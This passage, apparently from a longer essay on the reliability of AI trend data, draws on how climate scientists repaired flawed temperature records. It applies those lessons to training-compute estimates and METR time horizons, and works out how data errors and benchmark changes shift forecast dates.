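Epoch AI's database already has fields for much of the information a historian would want. Nearly every model has a link to a source, and the notes for Llama 2-70B quote the original document and show the arithmetic. Other fields are mostly empty. Utilisation, which the hardware method depends on, is recorded for only 63 of 3,731 models.

The database's documented fields don't include a reason for a blank cell, the number of independent witnesses, or a value's earlier versions. A short record could add all three:

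| Field | Theseus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the number counts | Possible wall positions, entered as FLOP | Operations in the training run |
| First source | Claude Shannon, the builder, 1951 | SemiAnalysis, unnamed informants, 2023 |
| Steps from source to value | Analyst's count from the maze layout | Chips × time × peak speed × utilisation |
| Independent witnesses | None for the number | One, with a partial check from the stated cost |
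| Developer's disclosure | Never measured | Withheld |
| Type of estimate | Indirect proxy | Calculation from second-hand inputs |
| Likely range | Factor of 10 either way | Factor of 3 either way |
| Earlier values | Value, date and reason for each change | Value, date and reason for each change |

For an empty cell, the disclosure field would record whether the value was withheld, never measured, not found or not yet looked for. A true zero would need its own entry.

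Anyone who copies a value into another dataset or a chart should copy its range and type too. Langlois and Seignobos describe such a warning as a label that the historian "has no right to remove". Filling in the record for thousands of models would take a long time, but Epoch AI marks only 138 as frontier models, and most forecasts of training compute rely on those.

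## What climate scientists do with flawed records

Tracing a number to its source can show that it needs a wide margin of error, but it seldom produces a better number. Climate scientists have had to correct their numbers as well, because they want to measure warming of less than a tenth of a degree per decade from thermometers that people read to forecast the weather or help farmers. Those people moved the thermometers, replaced them and changed the time of day they read them, and many of these changes left a jump in the record unrelated to the climate. Climate scientists try to remove these jumps, a process they call homogenisation.

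### Stations and their neighbours

When a station's temperatures suddenly drop, the weather may have changed or someone may have moved the thermometer. Nearby stations help to tell the two apart, because they share the weather but rarely move on the same day. Menne and Williams (2009), in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a program that applies this idea to American records in six steps:

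1. Pick about 40 of the 100 nearest stations, favouring those whose temperatures rise and fall most closely with the station's own. Subtract each one's monthly temperatures from the station's, so that the shared weather cancels out.
2. Search each series of differences for dates at which the average shifts.
3. Check whether an apparent shift is really a gradual drift.
4. Find the station responsible. A shift in the difference between stations A and B could come from either, but if A's differences with many other stations shift on the same date, the cause is at A.
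5. Settle the date, using the station's written history if it mentions a change at about that time.
6. Estimate the size of the shift from each neighbour separately, and adjust the record by the median estimate.

The program makes no adjustment if it has fewer than three estimates or if they disagree too much. At Chula Vista, California, it found two breaks in the daily highs, which matched station moves in January 1982 and April 1985.

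Breaks like these are common. Menne, Williams and Vose (2009), in *The U.S. Historical Climatology Network Monthly Temperature Data, Version 2*, applied the program to 1,218 long-running stations and found about one significant artificial jump for every 15 to 20 years of data. The station histories omitted about half of these jumps.

Before running the program, they corrected for the time of day at which volunteers read their thermometers. A maximum thermometer holds the highest temperature since someone last reset it, so a reset late on a hot afternoon can put the same heat into two days' records. Over the decades many volunteers switched from reading near sunset to reading in the morning, which removed the double counting and made the country seem to warm less than it had. The two corrections changed the US trends for 1895–2007 as follows:

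| Data | Daily highs (°C per decade) | Daily lows (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.018 | 0.054 |
| Corrected for time of reading | 0.033 | 0.076 |
| Breaks also removed | 0.064 | 0.075 |

The correction more than tripled the estimated warming in daily highs over the whole period, from about 0.2°C to 0.7°C. A correction larger than the raw trend needs a good explanation. Here the explanation is mainly that many stations replaced glass thermometers with electronic ones in the 1980s. Where the change made a detectable difference, the new thermometers read daily highs about 0.5°C lower.

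Correcting only the known faults in a record can bias it, as happened with an earlier version of the same dataset. That version corrected only the changes listed in station histories. For daily lows, the listed changes mostly lowered the readings and the unlisted ones mostly raised them, so correcting only the listed ones added warming that had not happened.

People who repair benchmarks run the same risk. OpenAI's engineers audited SWE-bench Verified by examining problems that its o3 model often failed. Fixing the faults they found would mostly raise scores. Tests that accept bad solutions would remain, because nobody had looked at the problems that o3 passed.

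Slow drifts followed by sudden corrections cause another difficulty. At Cheesman in Colorado, the nightly lows repeatedly drifted away from those of neighbouring stations, sometimes by more than 4°C in five years, and then jumped back. When Menne and Williams removed only the jumps, the remaining drifts added up to an impossible trend. They instead estimated each jump from the difference between the averages before and after it, which also removes most of the drift.

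Leaked answers can give benchmark scores the same sawtooth pattern. Suppose models really improve by four units in four years, but leaked answers gradually add a fifth unit to their scores. When a fresh benchmark replaces the old one, the newest model scores one unit lower. If a forecaster shifts the new scores up by one unit to close the gap, the series will permanently show five units of progress instead of the real four.

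### Buckets, engine rooms and missing decimals

For much of the record, sailors measured sea temperature by hauling up a bucket of water. Water in a canvas bucket cools by evaporation on the way up. Canvas buckets give readings about 0.4°C colder on average than modern insulated ones, according to *Of buckets and blogs* (Gavin, 2008) on the climate scientists' website RealClimate. Other ships measured their engine-cooling water, which had usually warmed up in the pipes.

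At the start of the Second World War, the data switched from mostly European ships to almost exclusively American ones, which tended to measure engine water, and the ocean seemed to warm abruptly. Night-time air temperatures measured on ships did not jump, so researchers concluded that the instruments were responsible. Correcting for the canvas buckets raised the early sea temperatures, which reduced the warming over the century. Skeptical Science's *Evaluating biases in Sea Surface Temperature records using coastal weather stations* puts the net reduction at 0.2–0.3°C compared with uncorrected data. The American land corrections increased the trend and the ocean corrections reduced it, which is some reassurance that the scientists were not adjusting the data to get a preferred answer.

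The first ocean corrections stopped in 1942 because researchers assumed the mix of measurement methods had hardly changed after that. In *A large discontinuity in the mid-twentieth century in observed global-mean surface temperature* (2008), Thompson, Kennedy and colleagues showed that this assumption was wrong. When they filtered out natural swings in the climate, such as El Niño, a sudden drop of about 0.3°C in 1945 stood out. British ships had returned to the record after the war, and many still used buckets.

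Researchers had attributed the weak mid-century cooling to air pollution and natural variation, but part of it turned out to come from the measurements. Thompson and colleagues still expected no change in the century-long trend, because an error in the middle of a series has little effect on its overall slope. An error in the middle of an AI data series could likewise create a false slowdown or acceleration while barely changing the long-run doubling time.

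To correct the post-war data, researchers had to know which ships had used which method. For *Reassessing biases and other uncertainties in sea-surface temperature observations measured in situ*, Kennedy, Rayner and colleagues searched observers' handbooks, old instructions and lists of ships. Britain's Meteorological Office supplied canvas buckets until 1957, and Danish sailors still used some in 1980. Some readings labelled as bucket readings probably came from the engine room, because hauling a bucket onto a fast ship was dangerous. From this evidence, they concluded that the general change to insulated buckets began between 1954 and 1957 and ended between 1970 and 1980.

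Their analysis stops in 2006 because ships' call signs later disappeared from some public data feeds for security reasons, and without them nobody could look up how a ship took its measurements. Closed AI models create the same gap in the most recent part of the compute record.

Errors can also enter long after the measurement. Existing estimates showed the north-west Pacific cooling in the early 20th century while the North Atlantic warmed at twice the global average. In *Correcting datasets leads to more homogeneous early-twentieth-century sea surface warming*, Chan, Kent and colleagues (2019) traced this pattern largely to errors in the data. They compared measurements from different groups of ships whenever two ships passed within 300 kilometres and two days of each other. They found 17.8 million such cases, according to ECO Magazine's *Correcting Historic Measurements Reveals a Simpler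 Pattern of Ocean Warming*.

Some of the worst records came from Japanese naval ships. According to Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, the US Air Force dropped the tenths of a degree when it digitised these records, so a reading of 23.9°C became 23°C. If all ten final digits are equally common, this lowers the average by 0.45°C. The navy's share of Japanese readings grew in the years before the war, so the Pacific appeared to cool rapidly between 1935 and 1941. Once the readings are corrected, the Pacific's warming is much more uniform.

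Analysts could look for hidden offsets in training-compute estimates similarly, by grouping the values by who estimated them and how. Models with two independent estimates would serve as the near-crossings. If the hardware method gave consistently higher results than counting operations, for example, analysts could measure the difference on models with both estimates and use it to adjust the estimates for other models. At best, dozens of models would have two estimates, so analysts could detect only large offsets.

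Some errors in ocean temperature records may still be uncorrected. Sippel, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations*, estimated the global average temperature separately from land readings and from ocean readings. The two estimates agree closely except between about 1900 and 1930, when the ocean estimate is 0.26°C colder. Natural variation is unlikely to explain the gap, which is well outside the range in 602 climate simulations. Evidence of past climate from natural sources such as corals also fits the land estimate better. One possible cause is an earlier switch from wooden to canvas buckets for sampling seawater, a change for which many records are missing.

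If Sippel and colleagues are right, the world warmed more slowly in the early 20th century than existing records show, but the total warming since the 19th century hardly changes. Between 1850–1900 and 2011–2020, the land-based version shows 1.06°C of warming and the ocean-based version shows 1.10°C.

### A hundred versions of one record

Kennedy and colleagues could only narrow down when ships changed buckets, so they published an error ensemble: 100 versions of their dataset, each combining a different set of plausible assumptions. Researchers can estimate a trend's uncertainty by fitting it to all 100 versions and looking at the spread of the results, without studying the bucket changes themselves.

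Ordinary error bars on each value can't do this. As Skeptical Science's *HadSST3* explains, independent errors tend to cancel in an average, but some biases affect many readings at once. If each of N readings has an independent error of typical size σ, and all of them share an error of typical size τ, the standard error of their average is

√(σ²/N + τ²)

If 10,000 readings have independent errors of σ = 1°C and a shared error of τ = 0.2°C, averaging them reduces the contribution of the independent errors to 0.01°C. The shared error still contributes 0.2°C, and more readings would not reduce it.

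Training-compute estimates show how much depends on which errors go together. Suppose an analyst compares ten models with ten others released five years later and finds that compute grew fivefold a year, a doubling time of 5.2 months. Every value has Epoch AI's best grade, a factor of three either way. The uncertainty in the doubling time could then be any of these:

| Errors in the compute values | 90% range for the doubling time |
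|---|---|
| Independent for all 20 models | 4.9 to 5.5 months |
| Shared within each group of ten, but independent between groups | 4.3 to 6.4 months |
| Shared by all 20 models | No error in the doubling time |

A reader who has only the grades can't tell which row applies. An ensemble would show which one does, because the compiler would make each assumption once per version and apply it to every model that depends on it. One version might assume that all the large runs of 2024 used 30% of their chips' peak speed, and another 45%. For time horizons, each version could assume a different overall error in the lengths of tasks that nobody has timed and a different gap between GPT-3 and its stand-in model.

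Climate scientists now carry ensembles from one study to the next. Skeptical Science's *HadCRUT4* describes a combined record of land and ocean temperatures that comes with an ensemble so that users can calculate the uncertainty in trends. Sippel and colleagues used 200 versions of the observations in their comparison of land and ocean.

An ensemble covers only the errors its compilers thought of. Kennedy and colleagues said their uncertainty estimates would be incomplete until other researchers had estimated the biases by different methods, and later work supported their caution. Davis, Thompson and colleagues (2018) still found notable uncertainty in how ocean temperatures varied from decade to decade after 1950, in *The importance of unresolved biases in 20th century sea-surface temperature observations*. The cold gap of 1900–1930 also appeared in an ocean dataset with an ensemble, which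 suggests that the ensemble's versions did not include a large enough error for those years.

### Testing a repair on invented data

Scientists can test a repair method by inventing a temperature history, adding errors to it, repairing it and comparing the result with the original. They can't check the repaired record for Chula Vista directly, because nobody knows the city's true temperature history.

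Menne and Williams generated 1,000 groups of 21 artificial stations, each with a century of monthly temperatures and no long-term trend. They added up to ten jumps to each station's record at random dates, then ran their program without supplying those dates. It found 67% of the jumps, and about 7% of the jumps it reported were false alarms. Most of the jumps it missed were small. The typical error in a station's trend fell from 2.46 to 0.40 standard deviations of monthly temperature per century.

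They then added gradual drifts to about 60% of the stations in the test. The share of false alarms rose to 20%, and the typical trend error after repair was 0.76, nearly twice as large as without the drifts. Estimating every jump from the simple difference in averages reduced the error to 0.49. They later used this method on the real data, which a test with only sudden jumps would have given them no reason to do.

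Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012), in *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures*, also checked the program's settings by running many randomly altered versions of it on artificial American records. This tests the choices made in repairing records, just as an ensemble tests the assumptions made in compiling them.

AI forecasters seldom test their methods like this. Ho and colleagues did, and found false accelerations 38% of the time. In a comparable test on artificial stations without breaks, Menne and Williams correctly found no break 99.5% of the time. They had neighbouring stations and much longer series to work with, but the comparison shows how much weaker the evidence for a change in AI's growth rate can be, even when the fitted lines look convincing.

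A good simulated history of AI would start with known growth and then add the faults found in real data, such as tasks that become too easy for the best models, leaked answers, a changing task set, and stand-ins for the oldest models. One group of researchers would build the histories, and another would estimate the trends without knowing the true growth.

The sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss would be a good first case. Researchers could simulate 13 models with the same release dates, a steady rate of improvement and realistic noise, then count how often fitting two lines produces an apparent acceleration that large. They could repeat the simulation with a hidden change of tokeniser partway through.

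### Linking METR's two task sets

METR's switch from version 1.0 of its task set to version 1.1 is a break with a known date. To compare the two scales, Costa fitted a line through the seven models measured on both:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, every model's horizon changed by the same factor, and the break is a level error. Otherwise, the horizons of strong and weak models changed by different factors, and the break is a slope error. Costa found a β of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390).

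The effect on a doubling time follows directly. Suppose the old horizon doubles every D days. In that time log₂ of the old horizon rises by 1, so log₂ of the new one rises by β. The new horizon therefore doubles every D/β days. METR's original doubling time was 212 days, which gives

212 ÷ 1.206 ≈ 176 days

That is about a sixth shorter. Other values of β within Costa's results give:

| Value of β | Doubling time on the new scale |
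|---|---|
| 1.021 (bottom of the 95% interval) | 208 days |
| 1.126 (lowest result with one model left out) | 188 days |
| 1.206 (main estimate) | 176 days |
| 1.275 (highest result with one model left out) | 166 days |
| 1.390 (top of the 95% interval) | 153 days |

The conversion makes more sense for the 2023–2025 trend, whose doubling time would shorten from 191 days to about 158. It should not extend back to 2019. GPT-2's horizon depends almost entirely on the very short tasks, which are in both versions, so there is no reason to expect it to change as the formula predicts.

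Joining the versions without conversion can cause an error of similar size. A forecaster measuring growth from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, released 27 months later, would get a doubling time of about 130 days with GPT-4's old horizon of nine minutes and about 110 days with its new horizon of four minutes. This is an extreme case, because GPT-4's horizon falls in the range where task length is a poor guide to difficulty.

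Costa's fit also treats the old horizons as exact. Random errors in them would normally make the fitted β too low, so the true relationship could be steeper. Costa recommends a method that allows for errors on both scales.

### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

For benchmarks scored in percentages, the answer also depends on the scale on which the analyst compares them. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU. Costa linked the two through six models and got these slopes:

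| Scale | Slope of the link |
|---|---|
| Logit, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] | 0.976 (95% interval 0.793–1.159) |
| Probit, a similar scale derived from the bell curve | 1.043 |
| Raw percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

On the first two scales, the new test looks like a harder version of the old one with the same spacing between models, but on the other two it seems to widen the gaps between models. If a model improves from 86% to 90% on MMLU and starts from 60% on MMLU-Pro, the slope for raw percentages predicts a gain of about 5 points on MMLU-Pro, and the logit slope predicts a gain of between 8 and 9.

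The logit and probit scales are better justified, because they reflect that scores can't exceed 100% and that the last few points are the hardest to gain. Costa warns that this doesn't make either scale correct. MMLU-Pro also changed the questions, the number of answer options and the amount of reasoning required, so it may not measure quite the same ability.

Six or seven models are also too few to detect small differences in slope. Costa calculates that with samples this small, an analyst has an 80% chance of detecting that a slope differs from 1 only if the difference is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 shared models for MMLU and MMLU-Pro and 31 for METR's two versions. A 10% error matters because it would change a doubling time of 212 days to 193.

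A careful choice of models could lower those numbers. The precision of a fitted slope depends on both how many models there are and how widely they differ in ability. Seven models spread twice as widely on METR's scale, with the same scatter around the line, could reveal a difference of about 13%. Costa therefore proposes that benchmark creators choose in advance a panel of shared models that covers the whole range of scores and several developers, and test all of them whenever the benchmark changes.

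The extra testing is manageable. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks per model, so testing 24 more models one after another would take between six months and a year. It might not need new runs for all of them. Where the old tasks remain in the larger set, METR could calculate a model's horizon on the old version from its existing results on those tasks alone.

### Where AI differs from the weather

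In the American network, 90% of stations have a correlation of at least 0.8 with neighbouring stations, because they share the same weather. AI models have no comparable shared influence. When METR changes its task set, all its later measurements change together, and Menne and Williams acknowledge that their method fails if every station changes on the same date. The closest substitute for a neighbouring station would be another organisation that measured the same models with its own tasks over many years, but Costa found no such organisation for time horizons.

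Different AI benchmarks can serve as rough neighbours for one another. If scores on one coding test jump while the same models' scores on ten others rise steadily, it is reasonable to suspect that the test's answers leaked. But the homogenisation program treats any lasting difference from the neighbours as an error and removes it, which for AI would sometimes remove a real difference. It would have erased Claude Opus 4.6's lead on a few of METR's public tasks, which METR considers a real ability.

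Physics also limits what a temperature record can show. The temperatures of the sea surface and the air just above it can't drift far apart for decades, so researchers could use night-time air readings to expose the wartime jump. No comparable law ties pretraining loss to time horizons, so when OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026 while its capability scores kept rising at their old pace, the mismatch didn't mean that either measurement was wrong.

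The level of a series matters more for AI forecasts than for measurements of warming. Climate scientists usually adjust old readings to match current instruments, so a repaired record can be too warm throughout and still show the right amount of warming. A forecaster who converts old time horizons to METR's newest scale also applies that scale's error in level to the whole series, so the predicted date for reaching a given time horizon would be wrong.

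Unlike climate scientists, who can't go back and measure the Atlantic of 1920, AI researchers can test an old model on new tasks if they have a copy of it. Open-weight models are the easiest to keep, and Costa suggests retesting a fixed group of them regularly. METR has already measured several, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, though it has to find a hosting company that runs each model correctly and doesn't retain the private tasks. For closed models, developers would have to keep retired versions available to evaluators.

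## How far data errors move the forecast dates

METR needs at least a week or two to test one model, and timing people on week-long tasks takes much longer. Remeasuring is slow, so whether an old measurement is worth repairing depends on how far its error moves the forecast date. Two short formulas give the size of that shift, one for an error shared by every point in a series and one for an error in a single point.

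### Errors shared by every point

The fitted line is log₂ y = a + t/D, and it reaches the threshold Y at t = D × (log₂ Y − a). Suppose every recorded value is k times too high. Every logarithm is then too high by log₂ k, and so is a, but D stays the same. Correcting the error therefore delays the crossing date by

D × log₂ k

If the recorded values are k times too low, correcting them brings the forecast date forward by as much as correcting values k times too high would delay it. The size of the shift doesn't depend on the distance to the threshold, so the same error moves a two-year forecast by as many months as a ten-year one. The shift is smaller when growth is faster, because growing by a factor of k takes less time.

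The next table applies the formula to METR's original doubling time of 212 days and to the 110 days that Faisal reported from METR's November 2026 update.

| Factor | Possible cause | Shift at 212 days | Shift at 110 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Which tasks happen to be in the set | 7 months | 4 months |
| 2.3 | Typical difference between the people timed | 8 months | 4 months |
| 5 | Contractors compared with maintainers, smallest gap | 16 months | 8 months |
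| 10 | The error Kwa and colleagues allowed for | 23 months | 12 months |
| 18 | Contractors compared with maintainers, largest gap | 29 months | 15 months |
| 41 | Benchmark-based horizons compared with Google's internal figure | 37 months | 19 months |

The last row uses the larger of the two gaps that Naam found. Even if that gap doesn't widen, AI would reach a given horizon on Google's own work 19 months later than the benchmark trend implies, so a forecast of mid-2027 would become early 2029.

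An error in the threshold works the same way. METR defines a month as 167 working hours. A forecaster who counted all 720 hours in 30 days would set the threshold 4.3 times as high and get a date 15 months later at the original doubling time.

Requiring more reliable AI also moves the forecast dates later. Time horizons at an 80% success rate were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%, so if horizons double every 212 days, AI reaches a given task length about 16 months later at 80%. The 80% figures are less dependable, though. METR (2026) points out in a note on the limits of time horizons that its formula has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately, so a model that gets better at the hard tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

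### An error in one point

For a single wrong point, the formula comes from the way least squares sets the slope. Let zᵢ be the logarithm (base 2) of the value at date tᵢ, and let t̄ be the average date. The growth rate b, in doublings per year, is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)zᵢ ÷ S, where S = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

The doubling time D is 1/b. Raising one z by d doublings changes one term of the sum, so the growth rate changes by

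d × (tᵢ − t̄) ÷ S

A point at the average date has no effect on the slope, however wrong it is. The formula also reproduces the corrected doubling time of 16.5 months found earlier for the invented series. The 2016 value in that series was two doublings too low and lay 5.25 years before the average date, and S was 38.75. Correcting it changes the growth rate by 2 × (−5.25) ÷ 38.75, or −0.27 doublings per year.

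The change also moves the middle of the line. A least-squares line always passes through the average date and the average logarithm, z̄, and in a series of n points z̄ rises by d/n. The new crossing date is therefore

t̄ + (log₂ Y − z̄ − d/n) ÷ (b + d(tᵢ − t̄)/S)

### METR's first series, point by point

METR's March 2025 study included eleven models that each had the longest horizon of any tested model up to its release. Their approximate horizons are enough to rebuild the forecast.

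| Model | Release | Horizon | Years from average date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | −4.3 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | −3.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | −1.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.6 minutes | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | +1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes | +1.1 |
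| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | +1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 29 minutes | +1.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | +1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes | +1.8 |

The average date is May 20, 2023, and S is 40.1. The growth rate is 1.71 doublings a year, which gives a doubling time of 214 days, within 1% of the published 212. The line reaches 167 hours in late October 2029.

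GPT-2 alone accounts for 45% of S. If its true horizon were ten times as long, d would be 3.32, and the growth rate would change by 3.32 × (−4.26) ÷ 40.1, or −0.35. The doubling time would then be 269 days, and the crossing date would move almost a year and a half later, to April 2031. If the horizon were ten times shorter, the crossing date would move almost a year earlier, to November 2028.

Errors that large are unlikely. A horizon of 24 seconds would put GPT-2 well above GPT-3 and close to GPT-3.5, and a horizon of a quarter of a second would be shorter than any task in METR's set. A twofold error is more realistic, and doubling GPT-2's horizon delays the forecast date by a little over four months.

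By comparison, doubling the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at the other end of the series, brings the forecast date forward by less than three months. Doubling the horizon of the original GPT-4, which came out close to the average release date, moves the forecast by only two weeks. This small effect is fortunate, because GPT-4's horizon lies in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. Using the revised horizon of four minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 delays the forecast by less than six weeks.

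Leaving out the three oldest models hardly changes the forecast date. The doubling time becomes 217 days, and the date moves by less than three weeks, to mid-November 2029. The line through the other eight models, extended back to February 2019, gives GPT-2 a horizon of 2.2 seconds, close to the 2.4 seconds METR measured. But the standard error of the growth rate triples, from about 5% to 15%. Including the old models therefore makes the forecast look much more precise, but that precision is justified only if their horizons are right.

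The stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 affect the forecast even less than GPT-2 does. If each had twice the horizon of the model it replaced, the corrected forecast would be three months earlier. If they reflect later improvements and should be plotted a year later, the forecast would be two months earlier. Leaving both out makes it six weeks later.

If the lengths of the long tasks are overstated, the effect is bigger, because correcting them lowers several points on the same side of the average. If METR's long tasks take people half as long as recorded, and this halves the horizons of all five models above 15 minutes, the doubling time rises to 239 days and the forecast moves 13 months later, to November 2030. This is a harsh test, because those models' horizons also depend on shorter tasks with better measurements. METR found that random noise in task lengths had no substantial effect on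 the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, but the error assumed here is a bias shared by all the long tasks.

Several of these errors could occur together. A twofold error in the oldest horizons would move the forecast date by about 8 months, the stand-ins by 3, the difference between people by 8 and the long tasks by 13. If these errors are independent, the combined shift is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 17 months. If they all ran in the same direction, the total would be 32 months.

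### Starting from a working week

Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update moved the starting point of the calculation to tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. Tasks that take a 167-hour month are 2.1 doublings beyond that. At 110 days per doubling, a model would reach them in seven and a half months, in early July 2027.

Slope errors have little effect on an extrapolation this short. If the doubling time is wrong by 10%, the date moves by about three weeks. The same error has a larger effect on distant thresholds, such as the horizon of 125 working years that comes up in forecasts of automated coding. That horizon is 12.6 doublings away, so its date moves by four and a half months.

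An error in the starting point moves the forecast more. If the week-long tasks really take half a week, the best horizon is 20 hours and reaching a month takes 3.1 doublings. This also implies a longer doubling time of about 133 days. Together, these changes delay the forecast by six months, to around the start of 2028. The extra doubling accounts for nearly four of those months and the slower growth for the rest.

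Even before the new tasks, the latest horizon was an unreliable starting point for a forecast. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings. If a forecaster extended the trend from that measurement alone, the forecast dates would span 13 months at 110 days per doubling, or 25 months at the original rate.

METR's March 2026 note also combines several corrections to that horizon. Four ways of fitting the success curve put Opus 4.6's horizon between about 8 and 12 hours. Correcting for noise in the task lengths lowered and narrowed that range to between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Also limiting the data to private tasks lowered the shortest estimate to 5 hours 9 minutes. The drop from 12 hours to that figure is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the recent rate. METR warns readers not to rely too heavily on the corrected numbers,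 because adding the same amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

### Training compute

Estimates of training compute have much wider margins than time horizons, but compute also grows quickly. The next table applies the formula for level errors to the margins in Epoch AI's three grades, at its central estimate of compute growth and at both ends of its interval:

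| Factor | 4-fold growth a year | 5-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ("Confident") | 10 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 10 ("Likely") | 20 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| 31 ("Speculative") | 30 months | 26 months | 23 months |

These are worst cases, in which every value in the series is wrong by the full margin in the same direction. A wrong assumption about utilisation could skew the estimates for all large runs the same way, but by well under a factor of two, which would move the forecast dates by less than six months.

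How far an error in a single value moves the forecast date depends on where that value falls in the trend. Suppose a forecaster draws a line from AlexNet in 2012 to Grok 4 in July 2025 and extends it to a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, 200 times the estimate for Grok 4. The line reaches that level in October 2028. If AlexNet's value is wrong by a factor of three, the date moves by about two months. If Grok 4's value is wrong by the same factor, the date moves by 10 or 11 months, because the error changes both the line's slope and the point from which the forecaster extends the line.

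A better figure for Grok 4 would therefore improve this forecast about five times as much as a better figure for AlexNet. Fitting the trend to many models reduces the effect of any one value, but most of the recent models in the series are closed, and the estimates for them may share the same errors.

### Three published tests

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR tested their own forecast of when AI would reach a one-month horizon. For each source of error they considered, they changed the data at random 10,000 times and recalculated the date. The date did not depend much on which tasks or models they included, or on the other choices of method they tried. Their range of late 2028 to early 2031 is almost the same as the range produced by making GPT-2's horizon ten times shorter or longer.

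METR's researchers trusted the trend less than that range suggests. They were fairly confident only that horizons were growing by between one and four doublings a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon would have to double 7.6 times to reach a month of work, which at those rates would happen between January 2027 and late 2032.

ErnestScribbler examined the uncertainty in human completion times, which the 2025 intervals mostly left out. Including it widened the intervals around the models' horizons by 14%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. In METR's first series, a 10% change in the doubling time, with the middle of the line held fixed, would move the forecast date by about eight months. A systematic error in completion times as large as the typical difference between people, a factor of 2.3, would move the date by about the same amount at the original doubling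 time and half as much at the recent one. Counting failed human attempts, which raised horizons by 28–47%, would make the date two and a half to four months earlier at the original doubling time. ErnestScribbler's results therefore support the doubling time more than the date. They leave open whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

The most revealing test of the three concerns the shape of the curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results up to GPT-5.2, used a Bayesian model, which combines starting assumptions with data to give a probability for each possible outcome. The model estimates an ability for every AI model and a difficulty for every task, and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The analyst then let ability follow four different paths over time. All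 four fitted the data about equally well, judged by how accurately each predicted results left out of the fit, but they led to very different dates:

| Growth of the horizon | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Accelerating, quadratic curve | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
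| Accelerating, power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The choice among the curves that keep rising moves the date when the horizon reaches one month by 10 months, and the date when it reaches 125 years by two and a half years. Fitting a fifth curve, in which the horizon becomes infinite at a definite date, was uninformative because the estimate of that date hardly moved from the starting assumption.

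These dates are not directly comparable with METR's. In the reanalysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 21 minutes, and the exponential curve reaches one month at 80% success in February 2029. At the estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon would be about 800 hours by then, so the analyst seems to define a month as 720 hours, counting all 24 hours of each day. With METR's threshold of 167 hours, the date would be about nine months earlier. The intervals are also too narrow, as the analyst acknowledges, because the model treats the human times as exact.

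The reanalysis also provides a check on the formula for level errors. An 80% horizon can describe a task of average difficulty for its length or a task picked at random. The horizon for a random task is much shorter, because some tasks are far harder than others of the same length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two figures are 21.1 and 0.8 minutes, a gap of 4.7 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, the formula gives a delay of 20 months. The date when the exponential curve reaches a one-month horizon also moves by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. The post's summary puts the effect at no more than about a year, but that estimate fits only the quadratic curve well.

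Some of the 26-fold gap may come from bad data. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models, whereas the reanalysis got much shorter ones. The statistician suggested that the reanalysis had treated errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, and recalled that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had been timed with people. If so, timing people on more of those tasks would narrow a disagreement of more than a year in the forecast dates.

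### Which years to fit, and what to count

Forecasters also choose how far back to start. Fitting only the six record-setting models from 2024 and early 2025 gives a doubling time of 127 days and a forecast date of October 2027. That is 25 months earlier than the date from the full series, a larger shift than from any single error tried above except a level error of more than tenfold. But six points make a weak trend, and the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from about three months to almost seven.

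Later in 2025, forecasters with the same measurements still had to choose which doubling time to use. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August, the three doubling times that ryan_greenblatt gave for different periods lead to dates in February 2029, September 2028 and November 2027.

By the end of 2025 there was better evidence that the pace had changed. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's series to October 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Growth that is 40% faster shortens the wait for any threshold by 29%. A forecast starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 212-day doubling time would therefore put month-long tasks 15 months sooner if it included the acceleration.

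METR had reasons to fit a single exponential. It reports on its results page that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the early data can produce very different ceilings. Nguyen and Fithian add that METR's method does not build in exponential growth, because it estimates the horizons without using release dates. These are good arguments for using an exponential to describe the past, but they don't show that its rate will stay constant. If the rate has already changed, the older data can be a poor guide.

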